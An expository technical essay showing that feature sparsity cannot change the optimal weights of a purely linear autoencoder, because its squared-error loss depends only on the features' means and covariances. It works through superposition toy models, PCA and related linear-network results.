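# Why feature sparsity cannot matter to a purely linear model

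## Features, sparsity and the linear model

A neural network passes information from layer to layer as lists of numbers. These lists represent properties of the input, called features, such as "this text is in French" or "there is a horizontal edge at this spot in the image". A layer often has to carry more features than its list has entries. Most features are sparse, meaning that they are absent from nearly every input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic and Harvard on which much later theory builds, gives the example that few words in a large body of text refer to Martin Luther King.

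Elhage and colleagues trained a purely linear model and note that its solution, if training goes well enough, is the same at every level of sparsity. Rarity alone made no difference to this model, although the same paper gives it as one of two reasons why sharing a dimension does less harm when features are sparse. Sparse features, the paper says, "are rarely active to interfere with each other". For example, two independent features that each occur on one input in a hundred occur together on one in ten thousand, so a model could store both in the same dimension and they would seldom overlap. The other reason is that a nonlinear step can filter out small errors.

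The average squared error of a purely linear model depends on the features only through their means and covariances (how much each feature varies and how features vary together). Two sets of features with the same means and covariances therefore have the same best linear model, no matter how rarely the features in one set occur.

### From features to a hidden vector and back

"Feature" is hard to define exactly. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions: any function of the input, a property that humans can understand, and a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron (one entry in a layer's list). They lean towards the last, though they admit it is slightly circular. The linear argument doesn't depend on which definition is used, because it takes the features as given. Here, a feature is one coordinate x_i of an input vector x with n coordinates,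 and it is zero when the property is absent. The activation probability p is the chance that x_i is nonzero, and the sparsity S is 1 − p.

An encoder compresses x. It is a table of weights W with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n, and it produces the hidden vector h = Wx, a list of m numbers. Column i of the table, W_i, is the feature direction of feature i. Written out,

h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + … + x_n W_n,

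so each feature that is present adds its own direction to the hidden vector, scaled by its value.

A decoder then estimates all n features from the m numbers. A linear decoder computes x' = Vᵀh + b, where V is a second table of weights and the bias b is a list of n constants. Strictly, b makes the decoder affine, but researchers call it linear. A linear encoder and a linear decoder, with no further step between or after them, make up a purely linear model. The model is tied when V = W, so that the decoder reads each feature along the same direction the encoder used to write it.

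Multiplying the two tables gives the end-to-end matrix M = VᵀW, which takes the input straight to the reconstruction. Feature i comes out as

x'_i = M_ii x_i + (the sum of M_ij x_j over all other features j) + b_i.

The term with x_i is the signal. The sum in brackets is interference, the part of a feature's reconstruction that comes from other features whose directions overlap with its own. Since n directions cannot all be at right angles in fewer than n dimensions, a model with a bottleneck must either have some interference or leave some features out.

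The smallest case has two features and one dimension, so the hidden vector is a single number on a line. If "is in French" points right and "mentions a dog" points left, then W = [1, −1] and h = x_1 − x_2. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement an antipodal pair. A French text with no dog in it gives h = 1. The tied linear decoder, with zero bias, correctly returns 1 for French, but it returns −1 instead of 0 for the dog, an error called interference. A French text about a dog gives h = 0, the same as a text with neither property, and the decoder returns 0 for both features.

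*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses colours to illustrate how information is lost when three features are represented in two dimensions. Red, green and blue are three arrows in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. A dark red, with one third of full red and no green or blue, lands on the same point as a salmon made of full red and two thirds each of green and blue, because equal amounts of all three arrows cancel. No decoder of any kind can separate the two. But if at most two of the three primaries are ever present, salmon is ruled out and every point in the plane belongs to exactly one colour.

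Sparsity can keep the information intact, but a linear decoder cannot recover it. A map of the form Vᵀh + b sends the plane of hidden vectors into a single plane in the three-dimensional space of colours, and black, pure red, pure green and pure blue do not all lie on one plane. The decoder must therefore get at least one of those four colours wrong, even though none of them uses more than one primary.

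### Which superposition

Superposition is the standard name for this kind of packing, but the word has more than one meaning, and whether it's true that linear models don't use it depends on the meaning.

Below, superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, along overlapping directions from which a stated decoder can read them back. The definition follows Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, who set two conditions on a group of features. Every feature in the group must overlap with at least one other, and a single decoder must recover each of them to a chosen tolerance. They measure recovery by

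R_i² = 1 − (average squared error on feature i) / (variance of feature i),

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a decoder that always outputs the feature's average. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, adopt the same two conditions and insist on naming the class of decoder. The two-feature line shows why they do. For independent features that are either 0 or 1, they calculate that a nonlinear decoder recovers almost all of each feature's variance as the features become rare, while the best linear decoder recovers exactly half at every activation probability. The same weights therefore count as superposition for one decoder and fail to count for the other.

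The wider sense of superposition drops the requirement about reading features back. Elhage and colleagues (2022) write at one point that superposition "simply means that there are more features than dimensions", and *Scaling Monosemanticity* applies the term to a layer that linearly represents many more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues also give a formal test, which is that WᵀW, the table of overlaps, has no inverse. Taken literally, this test is too broad. WᵀW is an n × n matrix with rank at most m, so it never has an inverse when m is less than n, and even a model that simply discarded the surplus features would pass. Elhage and colleagues are very unlikely to have intended this, since they present the linear model as a baseline without superposition.

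A definition of superposition that specifies the decoder can still include linear models. If the features are correlated strongly enough, a linear decoder can read more features than there are dimensions, which Prieto and colleagues call linear superposition. This depends on the features' covariance.

### The toy model of 2022

The question about sparsity and linear models comes from a small experiment in which Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network can store more features than it has neurons. Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so they used synthetic data. Their vector x represents the activations of an imagined larger network with one neuron for every feature. They built in three properties that they expect of real features: sparsity, more features than neurons, and unequal importance.

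Each x_i is 0 with probability S and is otherwise drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. In practice, Elhage and colleagues gave all the features the same S. They describe the uniform distribution as an arbitrary choice and say that an exponential or power-law distribution would have been just as natural.

They then compared two tied models:

- The linear model computes x' = WᵀWx + b.
- The ReLU output model computes x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where ReLU is the function that replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest alone.

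The two models are otherwise identical. Both use tied weights to make clear which direction belongs to which feature. The bias lets either model output the average value of a feature it does not store, which is better than outputting zero.

Both models train on the same loss, the importance-weighted squared error. For one input, this is the sum over all features of I_i (x_i − x'_i)², where the importance I_i is a fixed weight that sets how much an error on feature i counts. One experiment used 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before it. The linear model kept the five most important features at every sparsity. The ReLU model did the same when the features were always active, but represented more of them as they became sparser.

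The form of the loss matters as much as the missing ReLU. The loss scores every feature on every input, including the many absent features whose outputs should be zero. In *alternative models of superposition*, Roe and Goldstein (2025) scored only one active feature per input, and their model then fitted dozens of features into two dimensions without an activation function.

Raising S makes a feature fire less often, but it also lowers the feature's mean and changes its variance, so comparing sparse and dense versions of this data does not isolate the effect of sparsity. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, draw values symmetrically around zero, which keeps the mean at zero at every sparsity level. For a linear model, the activation probability then only scales the whole loss, so it cannot affect which weights are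 best. The variance still shrinks as features become rarer, and the active values must grow to hold it fixed too.

### How often a feature fires and how much it varies

Four summary numbers are enough to keep the changes apart. The mean E[x] is the average value of a feature over all inputs. The variance is the average squared distance from that mean, E[(x − E[x])²]. The covariance of two features is the average of the product of their distances from their means: positive if they tend to be high together, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero if they are independent. The covariance matrix Σ collects all of these, with variances on the diagonal and covariances elsewhere. (The closely related second-moment matrix holds the plain averages E[x_i x_j]. It equals Σ only when the means are zero.)

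Kurtosis is the fourth number. For a feature with mean zero it is

κ = E[x⁴] / E[x²]².

Fourth powers give great weight to large values, so κ is high for a quantity that is usually near zero but occasionally far from it. For a Gaussian, κ is 3. Some authors report κ − 3 instead, which can cause confusion when comparing papers.

A sparse sign feature is 0 with probability 1 − p, and otherwise +1/√p or −1/√p with equal chance. The positive and negative values balance, so the mean is 0. The square of the feature is 1/p on a fraction p of inputs and 0 on the rest, so the variance is p × 1/p = 1. The fourth power is 1/p² on the same fraction of inputs, so E[x⁴] = p × 1/p² = 1/p. Dividing by the squared variance, which is 1, gives κ = 1/p.

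| Activation probability p | Size of the value when active | Variance | Kurtosis κ | Chance that two independent features are active together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1.73 | 1 | 3 | 1 in 9 |
| 0.1 | 3.16 | 1 | 10 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

As p falls, a sparse sign fires less often, but each firing is larger by just enough to keep the variance constant. Anything that depends only on the variance will therefore be the same for the top and bottom rows of the table.

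The distribution is not peculiar to this problem. Garivier and Pilliat (2024), in *On Sparsity and Sub-Gaussianity in the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma*, use it to fill random matrices that compress data, where more zeros mean less computation. One step in their work shows that the link between sparsity and kurtosis is general. If x has variance 1 and mean zero, and is nonzero with probability p, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

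1 = E[x²]² ≤ p × E[x⁴],

so the kurtosis is at least 1/p. Sparse signs sit exactly at this minimum, because all their nonzero values have the same size. *Estimation of the sample covariance matrix from compressive measurements* (2015) reaches the same figure for similar matrices: entries that are nonzero with probability 1/s have a kurtosis of s − 3 after subtracting the Gaussian's 3, hence s before.

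Kurtosis is higher still when the nonzero values differ in size. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) show that if a feature has mean zero and its variance is held at 1, its kurtosis is the kurtosis of its nonzero values divided by p. If those values are uniformly distributed on an interval centred on zero, the feature's kurtosis is 9/(5p), or 180 at p = 0.01. At fixed variance, making a feature sparse enough always raises its kurtosis, but high kurtosis does not imply sparsity, since a quantity can have high kurtosis without ever being exactly zero.

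With n independent sparse signs, every variance is 1 and every covariance is 0, so Σ is the identity matrix. This holds whether all the features are active on every input or each is active on one input in a hundred.

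## Why the loss depends only on means and covariances

The argument that sparsity makes no difference to a purely linear model has four premises:

1. The reconstruction is an affine function of the input, x' = Mx + b, where M is the end-to-end matrix.
2. The loss squares the error on each feature and multiplies it by an importance I_i that is the same for every input.
3. The loss is an average over the whole distribution of inputs.
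4. The two distributions under comparison have the same means and the same covariance matrix.

Every choice of encoder, decoder and bias therefore has the same loss on both distributions, so the same choices minimize the loss on both. This is still true if the model must be tied or has only m hidden dimensions, because the losses are equal for each choice separately.

### The derivation

Start with the error on one input. Subtracting the reconstruction from the input gives

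x − x' = (I − M)x − b,

where I without a subscript is the identity matrix. Now split the input into the vector of means μ and the deviation from it, so that x = μ + z. Each z_j averages to zero, and the average of z_j z_k is the covariance Σ_jk. With A as shorthand for I − M, the error becomes

x − x' = Az + c, where c = (I − M)μ − b.

The vector c is an offset that doesn't vary from input to input. For feature i, write s_i for the sum of A_ij z_j over all j. The squared error on that feature is then

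(s_i + c_i)² = s_i² + 2c_i s_i + c_i².

Next, take the average over all inputs. The middle term disappears because every z_j averages to zero. The first term multiplies out into products A_ij A_ik z_j z_k, each of which averages to A_ij A_ik Σ_jk. So the average squared error on feature i is

(the sum of A_ij A_ik Σ_jk over all j and k) + c_i².

All higher moments drop out at this step because the square of a linear expression contains products of at most two feature values. Its average therefore contains only the averages of single values and of products of two values. It has no z_j⁴ term, which would bring in the kurtosis, and no term for how often a feature is exactly zero.

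Multiplying by the importances and adding up over the features gives the full loss,

L = tr(D(I − M)Σ(I − M)ᵀ) + the sum of I_i c_i²,

where D is the diagonal matrix of importances and tr (the trace) adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The last sum can't be negative, and the bias b = (I − M)μ makes it zero. With this best bias, the loss is

L = tr(D(I − M)Σ(I − M)ᵀ).

A simple check uses a single sparse sign x and a model that returns half of its input (M = 1/2), so the squared error is x²/4. At p = 1, the error is 0.25 on every input. At p = 0.01, it is 25 on one input in a hundred and 0 on the rest, so the loss, which is the average error, is still 0.25.

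Shi and colleagues give the same formula for features with mean zero and equal importance, and add random noise to the hidden vector. If the noise has mean zero and is independent of the features, it adds tr(VᵀΣ_ξV) to the loss, where Σ_ξ is the covariance matrix of the noise. So the sparsity of the noise doesn't matter either, and rare large disturbances increase the loss as much as frequent small ones with the same covariance.

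The higher moments drop out of the loss only if the first premise holds. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner study decoders that raise each output to an odd power. If that power is three, the squared error contains sixth powers of the feature values, and the product of input and output contains fourth powers. Two distributions with equal covariances can have different averages of these powers.

A covariance matrix leaves out many properties of the data besides sparsity. Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026) built data with another such property in *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*. They took Gaussian noise and shifted each input by random amounts, λ along one hidden direction and ν along another. The two amounts are uncorrelated but dependent, as can happen if ν tends to be large whenever |λ| is large. A rescaling then makes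 the variance along the second direction equal to that of the noise, so that direction cannot be detected from the covariance matrix.

A linear autoencoder (a network that reconstructs its own input) with one hidden unit finds the first direction, but its weights overlap with the second no more than chance would produce. An autoencoder of the same size with a suitable nonlinearity can pick up both. Both are trained to minimise reconstruction error, and the linear one has the lower error on new data, so its failure to find the second direction is not a sign of bad training.

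### More linear layers

Adding layers changes nothing as long as all of them are linear. If the first layer computes M_1x + b_1 and the second computes M_2h + b_2, the two together compute

M_2M_1x + (M_2b_1 + b_2),

which is again one matrix and one bias. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, use this to reduce a linear autoencoder of any depth to a single multiplication. The first premise therefore holds for a linear network with a hundred layers as much as for one with two.

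Baldi shows in *Linear Learning* that a deep linear network and its two-layer counterpart have the same set of possible end-to-end maps. If the narrowest layer has m units, the product of all the layers has rank at most m. Conversely, any matrix of rank at most m can be factored into such a product in many ways. The two networks therefore have the same lowest loss. Depth can affect the course of training, but not the loss of a given map.

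Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, point out that multiplying the encoder by any invertible matrix and the decoder by its inverse leaves the output unchanged. The best weights are therefore never unique. Sparse and dense features with equal covariance share the whole set of best weights, and two training runs may well end at different members of it.

### The toy-model data

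The data of Elhage and colleagues do not meet the fourth premise as they stand, because their means and variances change with sparsity. The active values, uniform between 0 and 1, have an average of 1/2 and an average square of 1/3, so over all inputs

E[x_i] = p/2, E[x_i²] = p/3, and the variance is p/3 − p²/4.

| Activation probability p | Mean | Variance | Ratio of off-diagonal to diagonal second moments |
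|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.75 |
| 2/3 | 0.333 | 0.1111 | 0.5 |
| 1/3 | 0.167 | 0.0833 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0308 | 0.075 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0033 | 0.0075 |

The variance is about 25 times smaller at p = 0.01 than at p = 1. This doesn't affect the best weights. The features are independent and equally sparse, so all covariances are zero and all variances equal the same number v = p/3 − p²/4. The covariance matrix is v times the identity, and with the best bias the loss is

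L = v × tr(D(I − M)(I − M)ᵀ).

The activation probability appears only in v. Changing it multiplies the loss of every M by the same factor, so their ranking does not change. If features differed in sparsity, their variances would differ too and could not be factored out of the loss.

As features get sparser, the variance rises from 1/12 at p = 1 to a peak of 1/9 at p = 2/3, then falls, returning to exactly 1/12 at p = 1/3. Features that are always active therefore have the same covariance matrix as features that are absent from two thirds of inputs. Every M has the same loss in both settings without any rescaling, provided the bias is optimal for each setting.

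Because of the factor v, raw losses at different sparsities are hard to compare. A linear model trained on sparse toy data reaches a much lower loss than one trained on dense data, but only because there is less variance to reconstruct. The measure R_i² divides the error by the variance, so v cancels:

R_i² = 1 − (the sum of the squared entries in row i of I − M).

For the antipodal pair, with W = [1, −1] and a decoder that halves the hidden value, the first row of M is [1/2, −1/2] and the first row of I − M is [1/2, 1/2]. The squared entries of the second row sum to 1/2, so R_1² = 1/2 for every activation probability p. This is why the best linear decoder recovered exactly half of each feature's variance at every p.

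The common factor leaves the best weights unchanged only if the loss has no other terms. Suppose we add weight decay, a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. For one feature stored in its own dimension with a tied weight w, the total loss is v(1 − w²)² + λw², which is lowest at w² = 1 − λ/(2v), or at w = 0 if that expression is negative. With λ = 0.01, the best w² is 0.94 at p = 1 but zero at p = 0.01, where the model drops the feature. Sparsity matters here because it shrinks the variance v while the penalty stays the same. With sparse signs, whose variance is always 1, the best w² would be 0.995 for every p.

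For a tied model, M is the Gram matrix WᵀW. Writing out the trace then gives

L/v equals the sum of I_i(1 − |W_i|²)² over all i, plus the sum of I_i(W_i · W_j)² over all pairs with i ≠ j.

The first part falls as the model represents more features, and the second part is the penalty for overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues call these two competing forces feature benefit and interference, and use them to explain the linear case. They adapted their formula from an analysis of linear networks by Saxe and colleagues, and kept its assumption that the inputs are Gaussian. The formula still applies to the experiment's sparse features once the bias has accounted for the mean, because a Gaussian and a sparse feature with the same variance give the linear model the same loss. This holds even though the sparse features are usually zero and a Gaussian feature almost never is.

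### What the bias does

The best bias is b = (I − M)μ. If the model reproduces feature i perfectly, with no interference from other features, row i of I − M is zero and so is b_i. If the model ignores feature i, row i of M is zero and b_i = μ_i, so the decoder outputs the feature's average, which for the toy data is 0.5 at p = 1 and 0.005 at p = 0.01. Sparsity therefore changes the biases of ignored features, because it changes their means, but it leaves the weights the same.

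Substituting the best bias into the model gives x' = μ + M(x − μ). The model subtracts the means, applies M, and adds the means back. Prieto and colleagues use this to justify leaving the bias out of their analysis of linear autoencoders, since the features can be centred first. Baldi and Hornik likewise mention that their results can be extended to networks with biases by subtracting the mean from the data beforehand or, equivalently, by adding a unit with a constant value.

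Without a bias, and without centring, the offset c is (I − M)μ and there is nothing to cancel it. The loss becomes

L = tr(D(I − M)C(I − M)ᵀ), with C = Σ + μμᵀ.

In a bias-free model, C is the second-moment matrix. The four premises are still enough, because two distributions with equal means and covariances also have equal second moments. But a change in the mean now affects which weights are best. In the toy data, the diagonal entries of C are p/3 and the off-diagonal entries are (p/2)² = p²/4. The ratio of off-diagonal to diagonal entries is therefore 3p/4, which falls from 0.75 for dense features (p = 1) to 0.0075 at p = 0.01. As a result, dense toy features behave as if they were strongly correlated, although they are independent, and sparse ones hardly do.

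Omitting the bias can change the best encoder considerably. One example has two toy features with importances 1 and 0.7, one hidden dimension, and an untied decoder. Without a bias, the encoder that minimises the loss weights the second feature 0.66 times as heavily as the first at p = 1, but only 0.017 times as heavily at p = 0.01. An experimenter might conclude from these results that sparsity had pushed the linear model towards giving the first feature its own dimension. With a bias, the best encoder ignores the second feature at both values of p.

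Tom McGrath, a researcher at DeepMind, found a related effect in a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues. McGrath solved the ReLU model exactly for two features and one dimension, ignoring the bias. When both features were dense and important, one solution had nearly equal weights of about 1/√2 each. Elhage and colleagues replied that they hadn't realised this could happen without correlated features.

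Mixing the two features gives a lower loss than keeping one because the model has no bias. Toy features are never negative, so with two positive weights the ReLU has no effect, and the model acts as a linear model without a bias. With weights of 1/√2, it outputs the average of the two features for both of them. At p = 1 and equal importance, this gives a loss of 0.083, while keeping one feature and returning zero for the other gives a loss of 0.333. A linear model with a bias can return 0.5 for the missing feature instead of zero, which lowers the second loss to 0.083 and removes the advantage of mixing.

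### An old result about linear methods

The dependence on means and covariances was known long before neural networks. In *On lines and planes of closest fit to systems of points*, Pearson (1901) looked for the line or plane that minimises the sum of squared perpendicular distances from a set of points. This method is now called principal component analysis (PCA), and it finds the directions along which data vary most. Pearson showed that the best plane always passes through the centroid, the point whose coordinates are the means. In a linear autoencoder, the bias similarly lets the reconstructions pass through the mean of the data. Pearson wrote that the complete solution "depends only on a knowledge of the means, standard-deviations, and correlations".

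One of Pearson's examples has ten points in a plane. Their means are 3.82 and 3.70, their standard deviations about 2.37 and 1.31, and their correlation −0.977. From these five numbers Pearson calculated a best-fitting line with slope −0.546. Any other set of points with the same five numbers has the same best-fitting line, even if most of its points are in one place and a few are far away.

Pearson also noted that the method has no unique answer when all correlations are zero and all standard deviations are equal, because every plane through the centroid then fits equally well. Independent, equally sparse toy features meet both conditions, so only their unequal importances make some features better to keep than others.

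Ordinary linear regression has the same property, as Pearson noted in the same paper. The model predicts a target y that differs from the input x, so the squared error contains products of two inputs, of two targets, and of an input with a target. The fourth premise must then cover inputs and targets jointly. Baldi and Hornik treat linear networks in this general form and describe the whole error surface, including its minimum and saddle points, using the covariance matrices of inputs and targets. Reconstruction is the special case where y = x, so all these matrices are the same.

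*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) relies on this result in studying how sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's activations down into sparse features, go out of date when the network changes. To get a version it can solve exactly, the paper replaces the sparse autoencoder with a linear one, whose expected loss depends only on the projection it applies and the covariance matrix of the activations. An old linear autoencoder therefore loses accuracy only if the covariance changes. If the activations became much sparser at constant covariance, its loss would stay the same. The paper presents the linear version as a tractable stand-in for nonlinear sparse autoencoders, not an exact model of them, and their loss could change even at constant covariance.

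The joint condition on inputs and targets is easy to overlook when the task is not reconstruction. Suppose a linear model receives a sparse sign x, whose mean and variance are the same at every p, and has to output x³. The covariance of input and target is E[x⁴] = 1/p, so the best linear coefficient is 1 for dense features and 100 at p = 0.01. Sparsity changes the solution, even though the model is linear and the error is squared, because it changes the covariance between input and target. When the target is x itself, this covariance is the variance of x, which is always 1.

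## What the best linear model keeps

When features are independent, the best purely linear model with m hidden dimensions reproduces m of them perfectly and drops the rest. It keeps the features with the largest product of importance and variance. Changing the activation probabilities can therefore change which features it keeps only if the variances change too.

### From the loss to a ranking

For independent features, the covariance matrix has the variances v_1, …, v_n on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The loss with the best bias, which depends on the data only through this matrix, becomes

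L = the sum of I_i v_j (δ_ij − M_ij)² over all i and j,

where δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Without a bottleneck, M could be the identity matrix and the loss would be zero. The bottleneck limits the rank of M to m, so the task is to come as close as possible to the identity with a matrix of rank m.

In *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank*, Eckart and Young (1936) solved a problem of this kind for psychologists, who wanted to explain a table of many people's scores on many tests by a few underlying factors. Their method splits the table into components, each with a non-negative multiplier (now called a singular value), and sets all but the m largest multipliers to zero. The remaining squared error is the sum of the squares of the discarded multipliers. For a diagonal matrix with non-negative entries, the multipliers are the diagonal entries.

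Eckart and Young gave every entry of the table equal weight, whereas here an error in entry (i, j) has weight I_i v_j. This weight is a product of one number for the row and one for the column, so it can move inside the square. Let N_ij = √I_i M_ij √v_j, and let T be the diagonal matrix with entries √(I_i v_i). Then

L = the sum of (T_ij − N_ij)² over all i and j,

and every entry counts equally. N has the same rank as M as long as all importances and variances are positive. The best N therefore keeps the m largest entries of T. In terms of M, this means M_ii = 1 for the m features with the largest I_i v_i, and zero in every other entry. The remaining loss is the sum of I_i v_i over the dropped features.

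The diagonal case has a short proof. Take any N of rank at most m, and let P be the projection onto an m-dimensional subspace that contains all its columns. (A projection leaves vectors in its subspace unchanged and sends vectors at right angles to the subspace to zero.) N has no part outside the subspace, so it can do nothing about the part of T that lies outside, which is (I − P)T. The loss is therefore at least the sum of the squared entries of (I − P)T, which works out as

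the sum of I_i v_i (1 − P_ii) over all i.

Each P_ii is the fraction of a dimension given to feature i, so it lies between 0 and 1, and these fractions add up to m. The sum is smallest when P_ii is 1 for the m features with the largest I_i v_i and 0 for the rest. Keeping only the m largest entries of T reaches this bound, so no other matrix of rank m does better. If the mth largest I_i v_i is strictly larger than the next, any other choice of the P_ii gives a higher loss, and the best M is unique.

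Baldi and Hornik proved the corresponding result for linear networks and also described the suboptimal solutions. Importances fit into their setting if the target for feature i is √I_i x_i. If all the I_i v_i are positive and different, every wrong choice of m features is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some small change in the weights still lowers the loss. For example, if a model stores feature 6 when it should store feature 5, gradually turning the stored direction from feature 6 towards feature 5 lowers the loss all the way. With 20 features and 5 dimensions, one of the 15,504 possible choices of features is the minimum and the other 15,503 are saddle points.

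### The linear model in the toy experiment

Elhage and colleagues ran an experiment with 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions. All variances were equal, so the ranking depended only on the importances, 0.7^i. The linear model kept features 1 to 5, as the derivation predicts.

Elhage and colleagues plotted the table of overlaps WᵀW to see what each model had learned. They used the length |W_i| to judge whether the model represents feature i. To measure how much feature i shares its direction with other features, they projected all the other features' directions onto it and summed the squares. In the best linear model, five of the lengths are 1 and fifteen are 0, and the measure of sharing is zero for each of the five kept features.

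The loss that remains is easy to calculate. As a fraction of the total importance-weighted variance, the unexplained part is

(0.7⁶ + … + 0.7²⁰) / (0.7 + … + 0.7²⁰) = (0.7⁵ − 0.7²⁰) / (1 − 0.7²⁰) ≈ 0.167.

So the best linear model leaves about 16.7% unexplained. The common variance has cancelled, so this figure is the same at every sparsity.

The same formula shows how much a linear model would lose by sharing dimensions. If all features have equal variance and the decoder is the best linear one for a given encoder, the unexplained fraction of feature i is 1 − P_ii, where P_ii is now that feature's share in the dimensions the encoder uses.

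| How 20 features use 5 dimensions | Importance-weighted variance left unexplained |
|---|---|
| Features 1 to 5 have a dimension each | 16.7% |
| Features 1 to 4 have a dimension each, features 5 and 6 share one equally | 17.8% |
| Features 1 to 10 form five antipodal pairs | 51.4% |
| All 20 features have a share of 1/4 | 75% |

Sharing one dimension between features 5 and 6 raises the loss only slightly, because the model gives up half of feature 5 for half of feature 6, which is 70% as important. Antipodal pairs raise it much more, because they give up half of each of the most important features for half of features that matter much less.

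As sparsity increased, the ReLU models began to share dimensions among features, starting with the less important ones and gradually including the most important. Antipodal pairs appeared first and other arrangements later. Elhage and colleagues saw much the same pattern with 80 features, 20 dimensions and importances of 0.9^i. The best linear model for that setup would leave 12.1% unexplained, again at every sparsity.

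### Are the kept features at right angles?

Elhage and colleagues write that a linear model gets a worse loss if it represents more features than it can fit orthogonally. The features their model keeps have orthogonal directions because its weights are tied. This does not hold for linear models in general.

In a tied model M = WᵀW, so entry (i, j) of M is the dot product of columns W_i and W_j. The best M has ones on the diagonal for the kept features and zeros everywhere else. The columns for the kept features are therefore orthogonal unit vectors, and the columns for the dropped features are zero. These conditions still allow any rotation or reflection of the hidden space, so a kept feature need not line up with a single hidden unit, even though it has a dimension to itself.

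In an untied model, the loss fixes only the product VᵀW. The kept columns of W can be any m linearly independent directions, because the decoder can undo whatever overlap they have. For example, two features in two dimensions could have the encoder directions

W_1 = (1, 0) and W_2 = (0.8, 0.6),

whose cosine is 0.8, so they are far from orthogonal. With the decoder directions V_1 = (1, −4/3) and V_2 = (0, 5/3), the dot product of V_1 and W_2 is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, and that of V_2 and W_1 is also 0. Both features come back perfectly, with no interference. An observer who looked only at the encoder might conclude that the features are in superposition, but there are just two of them in two dimensions.

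Baldi and Hornik already expected the invertible matrix between encoder and decoder to look "rather 'random'" after training. They suggested that this was why earlier simulations had not revealed the connection with principal component analysis, and why the work seemed to be spread evenly over the hidden units. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) gives an extreme example of this freedom in linear networks without a bottleneck, using weights that solve a task perfectly while the items' hidden vectors form the shape of an elephant. A model with a bottleneck has less freedom because it has no spare hidden dimensions, but the invertible matrix can still stretch and skew the kept features arbitrarily.

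Weight decay removes most of this freedom. In *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) applied it with strength λ to both the encoder and the decoder. They proved that V = W wherever the gradient is zero, so an untied model with this penalty ends up tied. In the example above, the squared weights of the encoder and decoder add up to 7.56, while two orthonormal directions in each would reduce the sum to 4 without changing the output. Any positive λ therefore favours the orthonormal version.

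If the features are independent, equally important and have different variances, the kept directions are at right angles, though the penalty shortens them, as in the earlier one-feature example. Kunin and colleagues tested their theory on synthetic data with 20 components of steadily decreasing size, of which the model could keep ten. The encoder and decoder converged to the same weights only when the penalty applied to each separately. A penalty on the product VᵀW did not make them match, because every way of dividing M between the encoder and decoder gives the same product.

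Weight decay can easily go unnoticed. In 2018, Plaut reported that trained linear autoencoders reveal the individual principal directions, and not just the subspace they span, which should be impossible with the plain loss. Kunin and colleagues began their study with this puzzle. They looked at the code and found that the training had used weight decay. Plaut withdrew his theorem after they wrote to him.

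Even with weight decay, the hidden space can rotate. Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, removed this freedom by penalising each hidden unit by a different amount. At the minimum, the least penalised unit carries the component with the largest variance, the next unit the second largest, and so on. Gradient descent finds the right subspace quickly but the right rotation slowly, because the loss hardly changes as the hidden space rotates.

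Without a penalty, the directions depend on how training starts and proceeds. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Broken scale symmetries in undercomplete linear autoencoders*, note that gradient descent with infinitely small steps conserves the difference VVᵀ − WWᵀ. If this difference starts at zero, it is still zero at the minimum, so the kept directions must be orthonormal there. Training from very small weights nearly meets this condition, so a model can end up with nearly orthogonal directions even without weight decay.

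Training on small random batches with finite steps breaks the balance. At the best solution, the remaining error on any input lies entirely in the dropped directions, so it produces no gradient for the encoder but a random one for the decoder in each batch. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth show that, as a result, the decoder's weights slowly grow and the encoder's shrink until the training steps are almost unstable. The model's output stays the same throughout, apart from small fluctuations. The length |W_i| is therefore a good test of how well a tied model represents a feature, but in an untied model a perfectly reconstructed feature can have an encoder direction of almost any length.

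### When features tie

The features in the toy experiment have a clear ranking because each is less important than the one before. If all n features instead have importance 1 and the same variance v, none ranks above another. The loss is then v times the sum of 1 − P_ii. The shares P_ii always add up to m, so the loss is v(n − m) however they are divided among the features.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner reach the same conclusion for tied models with a different argument. The variance such a model explains is v times the sum of 2λ_k − λ_k², where the λ_k are the eigenvalues of WᵀW (the factors by which it stretches its principal directions). Each term equals 1 − (1 − λ_k)², so it is at most 1, and at most m of the eigenvalues are nonzero. The explained variance therefore cannot exceed vm. A model reaches this limit when m eigenvalues equal 1, which means that WᵀW is a projection onto an m-dimensional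 subspace, and any such subspace gives the same explained variance.

With three features and two dimensions, one solution gives features 1 and 2 a dimension each and drops feature 3, for a total loss of v. Another discards the direction (1, 1, 1), which leaves three feature directions at 120 degrees to one another, each with squared length 2/3. The matrix M then has 2/3 on the diagonal and −1/3 elsewhere, so each feature has an error of v/3 and the total loss is again v.

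Elhage and colleagues say (1, 1, 1) is the best direction to discard when features are equally important and sparse, because an input lies along it only when all the features are active at once. This reasoning applies only if the decoder can exploit sparsity. For a linear model, discarding (1, 1, 1) adds exactly as much error as discarding a single feature, because the data vary by the same amount v along every direction.

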